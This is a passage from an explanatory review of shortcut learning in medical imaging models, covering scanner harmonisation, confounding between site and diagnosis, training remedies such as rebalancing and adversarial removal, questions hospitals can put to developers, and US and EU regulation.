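Suppose healthy people have an average cortical thickness of 2.5 mm and a disease lowers it by 0.2 mm. Scanner A has a shift of −0.1 mm and a scale of 1, and scanner B has a shift of +0.1 mm and a scale of 1.5. A patient's cortex measures 2.55 mm on scanner B, which is 0.25 mm above the 2.3 mm expected for a patient. Subtracting the shift leaves 0.15 mm, and dividing by the scale gives 0.10 mm. Adding this to the expected 2.3 mm gives a corrected thickness of 2.40 mm. On scanner A the same patient's cortex would measure 2.30 mm, and the correction would again give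 2.40 mm.

Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, applied ComBat to 2,108 scans from ADNI, a large American study of Alzheimer's disease. The scans came from 58 sites, each of which had used one scanner. After allowing for age, sex, diagnosis and a risk gene, average thickness differed between scanners at 92% of points in the brain. ComBat reduced this to under 0.5%. This is a weak test, because ComBat equalises averages directly. A classifier can also use how measurements vary together, and Rahbar cites work in which the site could still be predicted after such a correction.

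### When patients and controls come from different scanners

Now suppose scanner A is used only for healthy people and scanner B only for patients. The healthy people average 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 mm, and the patients average 2.3 + 0.1 = 2.4 mm. These data are consistent with a disease effect of −0.2 mm and a scanner difference of +0.2 mm, but also with no effect of either kind, or with a disease effect of −0.5 mm and a scanner difference of +0.5 mm. The regression has no unique solution, and scanning more people in the same arrangement would not change that.

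If a few patients were scanned on scanner A and a few healthy people on scanner B, the software can produce an answer, but it depends on those few people. If the researchers leave the diagnosis out of the model, ComBat treats the whole difference between the scanners as error. If one scanner has ten patients for every healthy person and the other has the reverse, equalizing the scanners' averages removes about two thirds of the average difference between patients and healthy people in the pooled data.

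Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, created this situation with ADNI data. They took 100 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 controls from one site, and 10 patients and 100 controls from another. For comparison, they built a second dataset with equal numbers of patients and controls at each site. The table gives the AUC of classifiers trained on the thickness of 74 brain structures, using a variant of ComBat.

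| Correction | Site and diagnosis linked | Balanced at each site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat without the diagnosis | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with the diagnosis, fitted on training data | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with the diagnosis, fitted on all data | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The site-only baseline for the linked data is (1 + 0.909 − 0.091)/2 = 0.91, higher than any of these results. In the balanced data, where knowing the site doesn't help prediction, harmonisation made no difference. The two datasets contained different numbers of people, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.71 may not be due entirely to the site.

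An experiment on age shows the loss of real information more clearly. Nieto and colleagues combined four datasets of healthy people, each covering a different age range. Without correction, a model's age estimates were off by 6.2 years on average. When they applied ComBat without age as a covariate, the error rose to 15.9 years because the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone.

### How the correction leaks the diagnosis

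A clinic could not reproduce the 0.84 in the table. ComBat's formula contains Xβ, so if X includes the diagnosis, the clinic must already know a new patient's diagnosis to correct the scan. The corrected value also depends on that diagnosis. In the earlier example, a measurement of 2.55 mm on scanner B becomes 2.40 if the person is labelled a patient, but 2.47 if the same person is labelled healthy. This small difference recurs in every region, and a classifier can learn to infer the label from it.

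Fitting ComBat to the whole dataset before splitting it causes another leak, because the test scans then influence the shifts and scales. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, which used scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites, shows that this can inflate results and provides a version of ComBat that estimates the shifts and scales from the training data alone. That version prevents this leak, but to prevent the first one, researchers must also leave the diagnosis out of ComBat, which is safe only if the diagnosis is balanced across scanners.

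Nieto and colleagues propose PrettYharmonize as a way around the dilemma. It corrects each test scan once for every possible diagnosis, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. The method never uses the true label, and it reached 0.84 on the linked data. But the test patients had the same link between site and diagnosis as the training patients, and on balanced data the method scored 0.71, the same as the other methods. In simulated data where only the site predicted the label, it lowered accuracy from between 75% and 83% to between 52% and 59%. This is still above the 50% expected by chance, so the predictions seem to have still relied partly on site.

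A hospital that installs a finished model also needs a shift and a scale for its own scanner. It may have scans from only a few healthy people to estimate them from, and including patients distorts the estimates. According to *Robust-ComBat* (2026), blindly mixing patients and healthy people can misalign even the healthy people's data. The paper proposes a small network that filters out probable patients before the estimation.

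### Scanning the same people on several machines

If the same person is scanned on two scanners within a short time, neither diagnosis nor recruitment can explain a difference between the images. These "travelling heads" studies can therefore separate scanner effects from differences between patients, which no statistical correction can do when each patient group was scanned on a different scanner.

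The most thorough recent example is ON-Harmony, which Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) describe in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*. Twenty healthy volunteers were each scanned on six of eight 3-tesla scanners in Oxford and Nottingham, made by Siemens, Philips and GE. Nine of them had five more sessions on one of these scanners, bringing the total to 165 sessions. The repeat sessions show how much a measurement varies on the same scanner. A perfect correction would reduce the differences between scanners to that level while preserving the differences between people.

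Such data can also show when ComBat works. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, 14 people visited four scanners, and measurements of 40 of 82 brain regions differed significantly between machines. ComBat and a correction based on the travellers' scans each removed these differences and raised the reliability of the measurements from 0.60 to 0.68 (1 is perfect).

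Rahbar describes an earlier study in which Yamashita and colleagues scanned the same people at different sites to separate two sources of site differences, the equipment and the people each site had recruited. The effect of each source was comparable in size to the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

Sending the same people to several scanners is expensive, so the groups are small and usually healthy. ON-Harmony's volunteers had an average age of 31.5, and their scans can't show how a machine images a shrunken brain or a tumour. Scanners can also change during a study, as ON-Harmony's Philips machines did when they received new software. *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington's disease* replaces travellers with healthy people of similar age and sex from each site. This is cheaper, but any unrecorded difference between the matched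 people again counts as a scanner effect.

### Does harmonisation improve disease classifiers?

Newer methods use neural networks to redraw the whole image in the style of another scanner. Developers often test these methods with a classifier trained to recognise the site from the original scans. If the classifier fails on the redrawn scans, they conclude that the information identifying the site has been removed.

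Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, tested that conclusion on 1,112 scans from 17 sites. They used balanced accuracy, which is the share of scans recognised at each site, averaged across sites. Their probe scored 0.95 on the original scans and 0.25 on scans redrawn by HACA3, a published method. A new probe trained on the redrawn scans scored 0.75, and one given only the distribution of brightness scored 0.71. Blurring the original scans lowered the first probe's score to 0.07, about chance level. The first probe had failed because the altered images differed from those it was trained on, so testers should always train a new probe on the corrected scans. Even then, a high score may partly reflect differences between the people scanned at each site, since a probe given only the outline of the head scored at least 0.73.

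For a hospital, it matters more whether the diagnosis improves. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) offer one of the most direct recent tests in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*. Their network uses the settings in the image header to learn to separate each scan into a map of the anatomy and a code for the contrast. Redrawing the scans of ON-Harmony's travelling volunteers with a common contrast lowered site-recognition accuracy from 0.79 to 0.42, while age estimates stayed about as accurate.

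The benefit for diagnosis was modest. Avci and colleagues trained Alzheimer's classifiers on Siemens scans and tested them on GE scans. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.60 with the original scans and 0.65 with the anatomical maps, but the difference was not statistically significant. On scans from the same maker as the training data, the maps gave a significant gain of about 12%. Those scans had no change of maker to correct for, so the maps may just be easier to learn from.

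The experiment also doesn't test for a shortcut, because every training scan came from a Siemens machine, so the maker could not predict the diagnosis. Researchers could test for one by linking maker and diagnosis in the training data and reversing the link in the test set, as Dhont and colleagues did with the sources of COVID-19 X-rays. If harmonisation had removed the shortcut but kept the signs of disease, the classifier would do about equally well with and without the reversal, and clearly better than chance.

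## Preventing the shortcut when data are collected and models trained

ComBat and similar methods correct for scanner differences after the images are acquired, but they fail when all the patients were scanned on one scanner and all the controls on another. Developers who are still collecting images can avoid that situation. Those working with existing data can change the images, the mix of patients or the training, but most of these remedies require knowing what the shortcut is and having a record of it for each image.

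### Collecting the images

The most useful step is to take both diseased and healthy patients from every hospital, if possible from the same departments and over the same months. Every trace a hospital leaves on its images then appears with both diagnoses, so the developer doesn't need to know what the traces are. The COVID-19 model trained at Henry Ford Health used both groups from every hospital and did about as well on outside images as on its own. The proportions also matter, because if one hospital supplies 90 sick and 10 healthy patients and another the reverse, the site-only baseline is still 0.9. This step also doesn't help with differences inside a hospital, such as the use of bedside X-rays for the sickest patients.

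Developers can also standardise how the images are made. *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400,000 images of skin lesions from seven centres on three continents. All the centres used the same model of imaging booth, in which 92 fixed cameras photograph the whole body at once. Software then finds the lesions and crops a 15 by 15 millimetre square around each one. This process evens out lighting and field of view and captures the ordinary moles that doctors rarely photograph individually.

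The booth can use polarised or ordinary light, so the choice of light could still identify a centre. The software exported lesions it had found itself only if they were larger than 2.5 mm, but it exported clinician-tagged lesions of any size. Any very small lesion in the collection was therefore tagged by a clinician, so its size may indicate that someone thought it worth recording. A simple classifier could also tell two British brain-scan studies apart even though they used similar machines and settings.

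Developers should record whatever they cannot standardise: the device, its settings, the view, the department, and any drains or markers. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, point out that their method for removing a shortcut works only for variables that a dataset records. A detector can sometimes supply missing labels. The NIH collection has no drain labels, so Zhao and colleagues, who retrained a pneumothorax model to counter the drain shortcut, first trained a drain detector on a labelled subset. It found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate, but they warn that its labels may still contain errors. The drain detector that Kina and Petersen built for CheXpert was weaker, with an AUC of 0.84 on only 60 images. They kept only the X-rays with the most extreme scores, which gives cleaner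 labels but discards many images.

### Cropping, masking and removing text

Cropping and masking prevent a network from using a shortcut by removing the pixels that contain it. This works when the developer knows where the shortcut is and it lies away from the disease, as with the markers at the edge of the Adelaide hip X-rays. It fails when the shortcut covers the whole image, as differences in sharpness and contrast did in the COVID-19 collections.

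The view of an X-ray, front-to-back or back-to-front, leaves traces across the image. Janizek and colleagues trained a network that told the two views apart without error. Its heat maps highlighted the side marker and the printed text, but also pixels all over the image, including the lungs. Even a network trained only on everyday photographs produced features that separated the two views. Blacking out the word "portable" would therefore leave nearly all of this information in place.

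Removing one cue can also make a model rely on another. Müller and Berens raise this concern about the COVID-19 models, which could have used markers, annotations or borders. After each edit, a developer should train a new network on images with the anatomy covered and check whether it can still predict the diagnosis. Developers must also make the same edit for both diagnoses, because painting out patches only beside benign skin lesions may have created a new shortcut.

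### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's chest X-rays to the training data, which should make a model more general, lowered accuracy in the worst-served group of patients in 47 of 108 comparisons. When they cut the two-hospital sets to the size of the single-hospital ones, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so the larger training set had been offsetting some of the harm. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was at the added hospital relative to the original one, the greater the harm.

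Balancing the data removes the link between hospital and disease. Compton and colleagues discarded healthy images from the hospital where the disease was rarer until it was equally common at both. The table shows the calculation for pneumonia in the NIH images and MIMIC, a large collection published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
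| MIMIC, images with pneumonia | 16,570 of 243,000 (6.8%) | 16,570 of 243,000 (6.8%) |
| NIH, images with pneumonia | 1,480 of 113,000 (1.3%) | 1,480 of 21,700 (6.8%) |
| Site-only baseline | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The hospital no longer predicts pneumonia, but about four fifths of the NIH images are gone.

Balancing improved the worst group's accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful cases. Only 33 of these 45 models then outperformed a model trained on one hospital, so in 14 of the 47 cases it would still have been better to leave the second hospital out. Balancing also backfired in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded so much data. With the number of training images held constant, accuracy fell in 16% of tasks, compared with 27% otherwise.

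Part of the gain may come from training on a higher proportion of diseased images, rather than from relying less on the hospital. The median accuracy in the worst group was only 0.16 for pneumonia, which almost certainly means that the models missed most of the sick patients in that group. Discarding healthy images raises the proportion of diseased ones, so the model gives everyone higher scores. More sick patients then pass the threshold used to calculate accuracy, whether or not the model recognises the hospital. Reporting AUCs within each hospital as well would help to separate the two effects.

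Balancing can also leave a model dependent on the hospital in a subtler way. Suppose one of two hospitals uses software that makes lungs look denser. Even if disease is equally common at both, a network does best by recognising the hospital and interpreting the same grey shadow differently at each, and neither interpretation may be right for images from a third hospital. Compton and colleagues draw on theoretical work to make the general point that hospital and label can be unrelated overall but related once the image is known.

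### Reweighting the groups

Reweighting keeps every image but changes how much each one counts. Janizek and colleagues tested a version called instance weighting on CheXpert, where the shortcut was the view. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ wᵢ × loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with wᵢ = P(yᵢ)/P(yᵢ | vᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, yᵢ is its label and vᵢ is its view. The weight is how common the label is overall, divided by how common it is among images with the same view. About 2.4% of all the CheXpert images had a pneumonia label, compared with 3.9% of those taken back to front and 2.1% of those taken front to back. A pneumonia image therefore gets a weight of 0.62 in the first view and 1.14 in the second, while healthy images get weights close to 1. After weighting, pneumonia is equally common in both views.

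Fixed weights take no account of which patients the network finds hardest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of the group that is doing worst at the time, a method called group DRO:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss in group g, such as patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, and θ represents the network's weights. The method requires a group label for every training image, but not when the model is in use.

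Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to reduce the loss in its worst-performing group, fails if the network is large enough to memorise the training images, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues showed this by training models to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, changed it to 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO. A medical dataset with only a few dozen patients in its smallest group would face the same risk.

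### Adversarial removal

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which predicts the shortcut from the output of the diagnostic network. In the version that Janizek and colleagues used, the adversary g sees only the pneumonia score and predicts the view. The objective is

min over f, max over g: L_disease(f) − λ L_view(f, g)

L_disease is the ordinary diagnostic loss and L_view is the adversary's loss. The software alternates between adjusting the adversary to lower L_view and adjusting the diagnostic network f to lower L_disease and raise L_view. The factor λ sets how much weight f's training gives to raising L_view. If training succeeds, the adversary does no better than chance, so the score carries no information about the view.

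The adversary is also useful for testing whether a model relies on a shortcut. Networks trained on CheXpert could predict both the view and the patient's sex from the X-rays almost perfectly. But an adversary given the score of an ordinary pneumonia model could predict the view and not the sex. Pneumonia was about equally common in men and women.

Janizek and colleagues compared several remedies by training on CheXpert and testing on MIMIC. For "matching", they deleted 77,117 front-to-back images, 35% of the training data, to equalise prevalence between the views. For "view as input", they gave the view to the final layer as an extra feature, then set that feature to its average when testing on MIMIC.

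| Method | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Instance weighting | 0.685 | 0.648 |
| Matching | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| View as input | 0.793 | 0.715 |

Adversarial training to remove information about the X-ray view lowered performance by 0.044 on internal data and raised it by 0.036 on external data. These datasets suited the method because pneumonia in CheXpert was more common in the back-to-front view, the reverse of the usual pattern. If MIMIC follows the usual pattern, a model that had learned CheXpert's link between view and pneumonia would make more errors there. If both hospitals had the same pattern, removing view information might only have reduced accuracy.

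The poor result for instance weighting is hard to trust, because weights between 0.62 and 1.14 are too mild to explain a drop of more than 0.1 in internal performance. The team applied the weights by changing how often each image was drawn during training, and something in that procedure may have caused the drop. The team also ran each method only three times.

### When removal takes the disease with it

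Forcing a model's scores to have the same distribution at every hospital causes errors if the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose adversarial training did this for Mount Sinai and NIH, where 34.2% and 1.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label. At any threshold, the model would then flag the same share of X-rays at both. If it flagged 34.2%, it would wrongly flag at least 33% of NIH's X-rays. If it flagged 1.2%, it would miss pneumonia in at least 33% of Mount Sinai's X-rays. A threshold in between would split the errors between the two hospitals.

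*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that make features identical across sites while minimising training error are "fundamentally flawed" when prevalence differs between sites.

The usual solution is to remove the shortcut only among patients with the same diagnosis. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, did this for a network that detects HIV infection from brain MRI. The HIV patients were on average six years older than the controls, so age was the confounder. Their adversary predicted age from the network's features, using only the controls. In an age-matched subset, balanced accuracy rose from 68.4% to 74.2%, and the share of younger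 HIV patients detected rose from 36.3% to 62.7%.

In a second experiment, the network predicted sex from teenagers' brain scans, with puberty as the confounder, and accuracy depended on which group the adversary was trained on. In a subset matched for puberty, accuracy was 87.3% with ordinary training, 83.3% with an adversary trained on everyone, 84.3% with one trained only on girls, and 88.5% with one trained only on boys. A developer would have to try the options and choose between them on data separate from the final test. According to *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024), matching features within each diagnosis may still not be enough when prevalence differs.

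### A benchmark of feature disentanglement

Feature disentanglement keeps the information about the confounder but stores it apart from the information about the disease. In the benchmark by Müller and Berens, a network reduces each image to four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predict the disease and the other two, z₂, predict the confounder. Training minimises

L_class + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where L_class is the average loss for the two predictions and D measures how strongly the pairs depend on each other. Müller and Berens compared three choices of D:

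- Distance correlation (dCor), which is zero only if the pairs are independent.
- Mutual information, estimated by an extra network (MINE), which is also zero only for independent pairs.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions of the two pairs.

They also tested adversarial training and rebalancing, which repeats images from the rarer combinations of label and confounder. In total they compared ten approaches, including ordinary training and rebalancing combined with each of the other methods.

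There were three datasets, each with a different confounder. For handwritten digits, the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was line thickness. For CheXpert, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex. For cross-sectional scans of the retina, the task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitates acquisition noise.

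In each training set, label and confounder matched in 95% of the images, and both labels were about equally common. A rule that used only the confounder would have an AUC of 0.95 on such data and 0.05 on a test set with the link reversed. The table gives AUCs on test sets with no link ("balanced") and with a reversed link. "Sex readable" is the share of CheXpert images for which a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from z₁, where 50% is chance. Adversarial training doesn't split the features, so for that method the classifier used all of them. The last column gives the training time for CheXpert on one graphics card.

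| Method | Fluid, balanced | Fluid, reversed | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, reversed | Sex readable | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| dCor | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
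| dCor, rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

On the digits, the reversed link lowered the AUC of ordinary training only to 0.88, while rebalanced dCor and MINE both reached 0.98. MINE took 501 minutes and rebalanced dCor took 3.

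Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with disentanglement. Their results on retinal scans support this: the combination scored 0.98 on the reversed test and rebalancing alone scored 0.90, although the score for rebalancing varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.09). On chest X-rays, the two approaches scored 0.84 and 0.85, a difference well within the variation between runs. Rebalancing is the obvious remedy to try first, since it is simple and fast and provided most of the benefit. After rebalancing, the patient's sex could still be read from the model's encoding in 67% of cases, with hardly any loss of AUC, which is another sign that a model may encode an attribute without relying on it much.

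MMD's formula probably explains its weak results. Two pairs of numbers can have identical distributions and still contain exactly the same information, so the penalty can fall to zero without separating the information in them. Müller and Berens suspect that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

How much the methods helped depended on how often the label and confounder matched in the training images. On the digits, no method helped much until they matched in more than 85% of images, and on the retinal scans gains appeared at around 90%. On CheXpert, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The experiment planted only one confounder, and every method had correct labels for it. Real collections contain several shortcuts at once, some of them unrecorded, which the benchmark does not test.

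### Retraining the last layer

Most of these remedies change the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that a network relying on a shortcut has often also learned the real features but gives them too little weight. They train a new last layer, with the rest of the network frozen, on a small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. In the earlier example with lung density and scanner, this would reset the scanner's weight w to about zero. On the photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

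Retraining the last layer takes minutes, but it needs images of every combination of shortcut and label, including the rare ones. It also cannot recover features that the network never learned or that were lost in earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit when the shortcut was very simple, the real feature was complex and the two always coincided in training. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes lose useful attributes before the last layer, and they got better results by retraining on features from all layers.

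Results for chest drains are less encouraging than those for faces. Kina and Petersen's ordinary network had an AUC of 0.23 on images where the usual link between drain and pneumothorax did not hold. Retraining the last layer raised this only to 0.45, still no better than guessing.

A developer without labels for the shortcut might look for it among the network's features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes AI agents that do this for a pneumothorax classifier. Each agent sees the five training X-rays on which one feature responds most strongly and judges whether that feature represents the disease itself or its treatment and the setting of the image. This could reveal an unlabelled chest drain, but a difference in noise or sharpness would be hard to recognise from five images.

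### Remove the context or declare it?

Kina and Petersen object to removing context at all. They argue that making features blind to an attribute discards useful information, and that the real fault lies in the probabilities. If 75% of the patients with a drain have a pneumothorax in the training data, and 25% of those without, a well-calibrated model has to start from different odds in the two groups. Their remedy is to tell the model whether there is a drain and then cancel this difference:

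corrected odds = model's odds × (reference odds/group's odds)

With a reference prevalence of 50%, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.5, because the odds of 3 are divided by 3. A score of 0.25 for a patient without a drain also becomes 0.5. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group.

For the ordinary network, the correction raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images that broke the pattern and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on images that followed it. An adversarial method reached about 0.68 on both, so the correction's advantage is modest for a test with 100 images. The correction seems to have gone too far on a classifier built on the foundation model MedImageInsight, where the AUC became 0.90 on images that broke the pattern and only 0.73 on those that followed it. This classifier may have come to treat a drain as evidence against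 a pneumothorax.

Janizek and colleagues' comparison shows a weakness of adding context as an input. A model given the view as an input reached an external AUC of 0.715, only slightly above the 0.703 of standard training and below the 0.739 of adversarial training. The network can still infer the view from the pixels, so the added input may account for only part of the view's influence.

Lettering, compression and scanner noise are the strongest candidates for removal, because they give a doctor no useful information about the patient and their link to disease can change when the hospital buys a new machine. Age, a bedside X-ray or a drain can be real evidence about the patient, but the doctor usually knows about them already. A model could keep such context out of the image score and show its effect separately. In the earlier example, the odds of pneumonia were 1 to 4, and being X-rayed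 in bed doubled them to 2 to 4. If the signs in the lungs then triple the odds, they become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A doctor who sees the two factors separately and has already allowed for the bedside X-ray can apply only the factor of three and reach the same 60%.

This works only if the image score doesn't depend on the view among patients with the same diagnosis, so the view's influence on the score still has to be removed even when the context is declared. Someone also has to supply the context for every patient and estimate its effect anew at each hospital. Neither Janizek and colleagues nor Kina and Petersen tested whether doctors make better decisions with such a display. The radiologists who treated AI predictions and their own information as independent might still double-count the fact that a patient was in bed.

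## Judging a model before a hospital uses it

A hospital that buys a finished model cannot control how the developer collected the images or trained the network, but it can read the published study or product file, ask the developer for missing figures, and test the model on its own patients. Reading and asking take little effort and are sometimes enough to reject a product.

### Questions for a paper or product file

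Suppose a developer reports an AUC of 0.90 for detecting a lung disease on 3,000 test images from two hospitals. A reader can work through these questions in order.

1. Where did the diseased and healthy images come from? It is a bad sign if the two groups came from different hospitals, departments or years, or if the healthy images came from a public collection. If the sources don't overlap at all, no accuracy figure in the file can separate the disease from the source, and the reader can stop here.
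2. How common was the disease at each hospital, on each scanner and in each view? A file that gives only totals should worry the reader. In the example, the developer supplies the counts on request: 400 of 1,000 images showed the disease at hospital A and 100 of 2,000 at hospital B.
3. What AUC does the site-only baseline reach? Hospital A supplied 80% of the diseased images and 24% of the healthy ones, so the baseline is (1 + 0.80 − 0.24)/2 = 0.78. The closer this comes to the model's AUC, the less the model's AUC proves. The reader should repeat the calculation with scanners and views in place of hospitals.
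4. What is the AUC within each hospital? If the file gives only the pooled figure, the reader can work out how low the others might be. In the example, 34.4% of the pairs of one diseased and one healthy image come from a single hospital. If the model ranked all the other pairs correctly, its average AUC within the hospitals would be only (0.90 − 0.656)/0.344 = 0.71.
5. Did the external test use the threshold that the product uses? An external AUC can hide a large loss of sensitivity, as it did when the Adelaide hip model went to Stanford. Results that mix external with internal images, or a threshold that the developer chose after seeing the external results, are also reasons for doubt.
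6. How does the model do on patients whom hospitals treat or image differently? The file should contain a subgroup audit with case numbers and confidence intervals. "No significant difference" means little if the subgroup had 15 patients.
7. Has anyone changed the suspected cue and left the disease alone? Paired images or a matched test set would answer this. Heat maps without bright corners would not, and neither would a test that only removed a cue and never added it.
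8. Does the file describe the product on sale? The reader should compare the software version, the threshold and the list of scanners with what the hospital will use. A scanner missing from the list is untested.

A missing answer doesn't show that a model relies on a shortcut, and older studies often left out these details. But a developer who has the test data can quickly produce the counts for questions 2 to 4, so a refusal is a reason to consider a different model.

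### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including diagnostic software. Developers bring most imaging models to market by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Authorisation therefore doesn't mean that anyone has tested the model for shortcuts.

The most relevant official text, the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes it as a 67-page document that covers a product's life from design to maintenance. The draft recommends that a developer's marketing submission include a description of where the data came from and how the model performs in relevant subgroups, which would answer several of the questions above.

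The FDA's published list for fiscal 2026 gave the final version lower priority. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even final guidance will not bind developers, who may satisfy the law in other ways. In August, the agency also issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). In it, the agency asks for comments on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, but sets no requirements.

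### European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic models to undergo a clinical evaluation before sale and surveillance afterwards, but it doesn't prescribe a within-hospital AUC or a matched test.

The AI Act of 2024 adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic imaging models. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety. The data must also suit the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used. Under that rule, it would be hard to defend selling a model for use on all manufacturers' scanners if it was trained only on images from one manufacturer's, though the Act doesn't name a test for this.

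None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products covered by existing safety law. A model on the market by then will have to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which may affect some public hospitals.

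The Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. A new paragraph of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets it limit specific duties where product law already protects people equally well. The Commission has to adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate reform, could go further. It would simplify the device rules and change the list that ties medical devices to the AI Act. The July regulation made a similar change for machinery. The Act's requirements no longer apply to machinery directly, and the Commission must write corresponding ones into the machinery rules.

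TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that the proposed reform of EU medical device rules would effectively remove medical devices from the AI Act. TÜV-Verband isn't neutral, because it represents German testing organisations that earn money from independent checks. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband repeated that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. The reform is not yet law, because Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a final text.

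A hospital buying a model in December 2026 can't assume the AI Act required anyone to check the model for scanner shortcuts, but it can write the Act's data requirements into its purchase contract.

### Reporting standards

Three checklists tell researchers what to include in a published study. Journals may insist on them, but they are not law.

- CLAIM, which Tejani and colleagues updated in 2024, covers AI in medical imaging. It asks how the images were acquired, whether the training and test data were separated by patient or by institution, and how the model did on external data.
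- TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Its 27 items include the number and location of the centres, and any differences in performance between hospitals.
- STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It has 40 items and adds questions about the dataset, algorithmic bias and fairness to an older checklist.

A reader should be able to answer questions 1 and 5, and often part of question 6, from a paper that follows these checklists. But the checklists govern what researchers report, not what they test. A study can satisfy the item on data sources by truthfully stating that all the diseased images came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. None of the three checklists includes a site-only baseline, so readers usually have to calculate it themselves.

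### What authorised devices disclose

American buyers can look up a product on the public list of authorised AI devices described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, then read the FDA's summary of the evidence. These summaries often omit the hospitals where the device was tested. In 2021, Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices for *How medical AI devices are evaluated* and found no publicly reported multi-site test for 93 of them. Only 41 summaries gave the number of test sites, and 12 of those listed one or two.

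A larger count from 2025 suggests that subgroup results are also scarce. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 devices, about three quarters of them for radiology, and found a clinical performance study for 505. Of these, 145 had results by sex and 117 by age. Sex and age are among the easiest attributes to obtain, so results by scanner or bedside view are unlikely to be more common.

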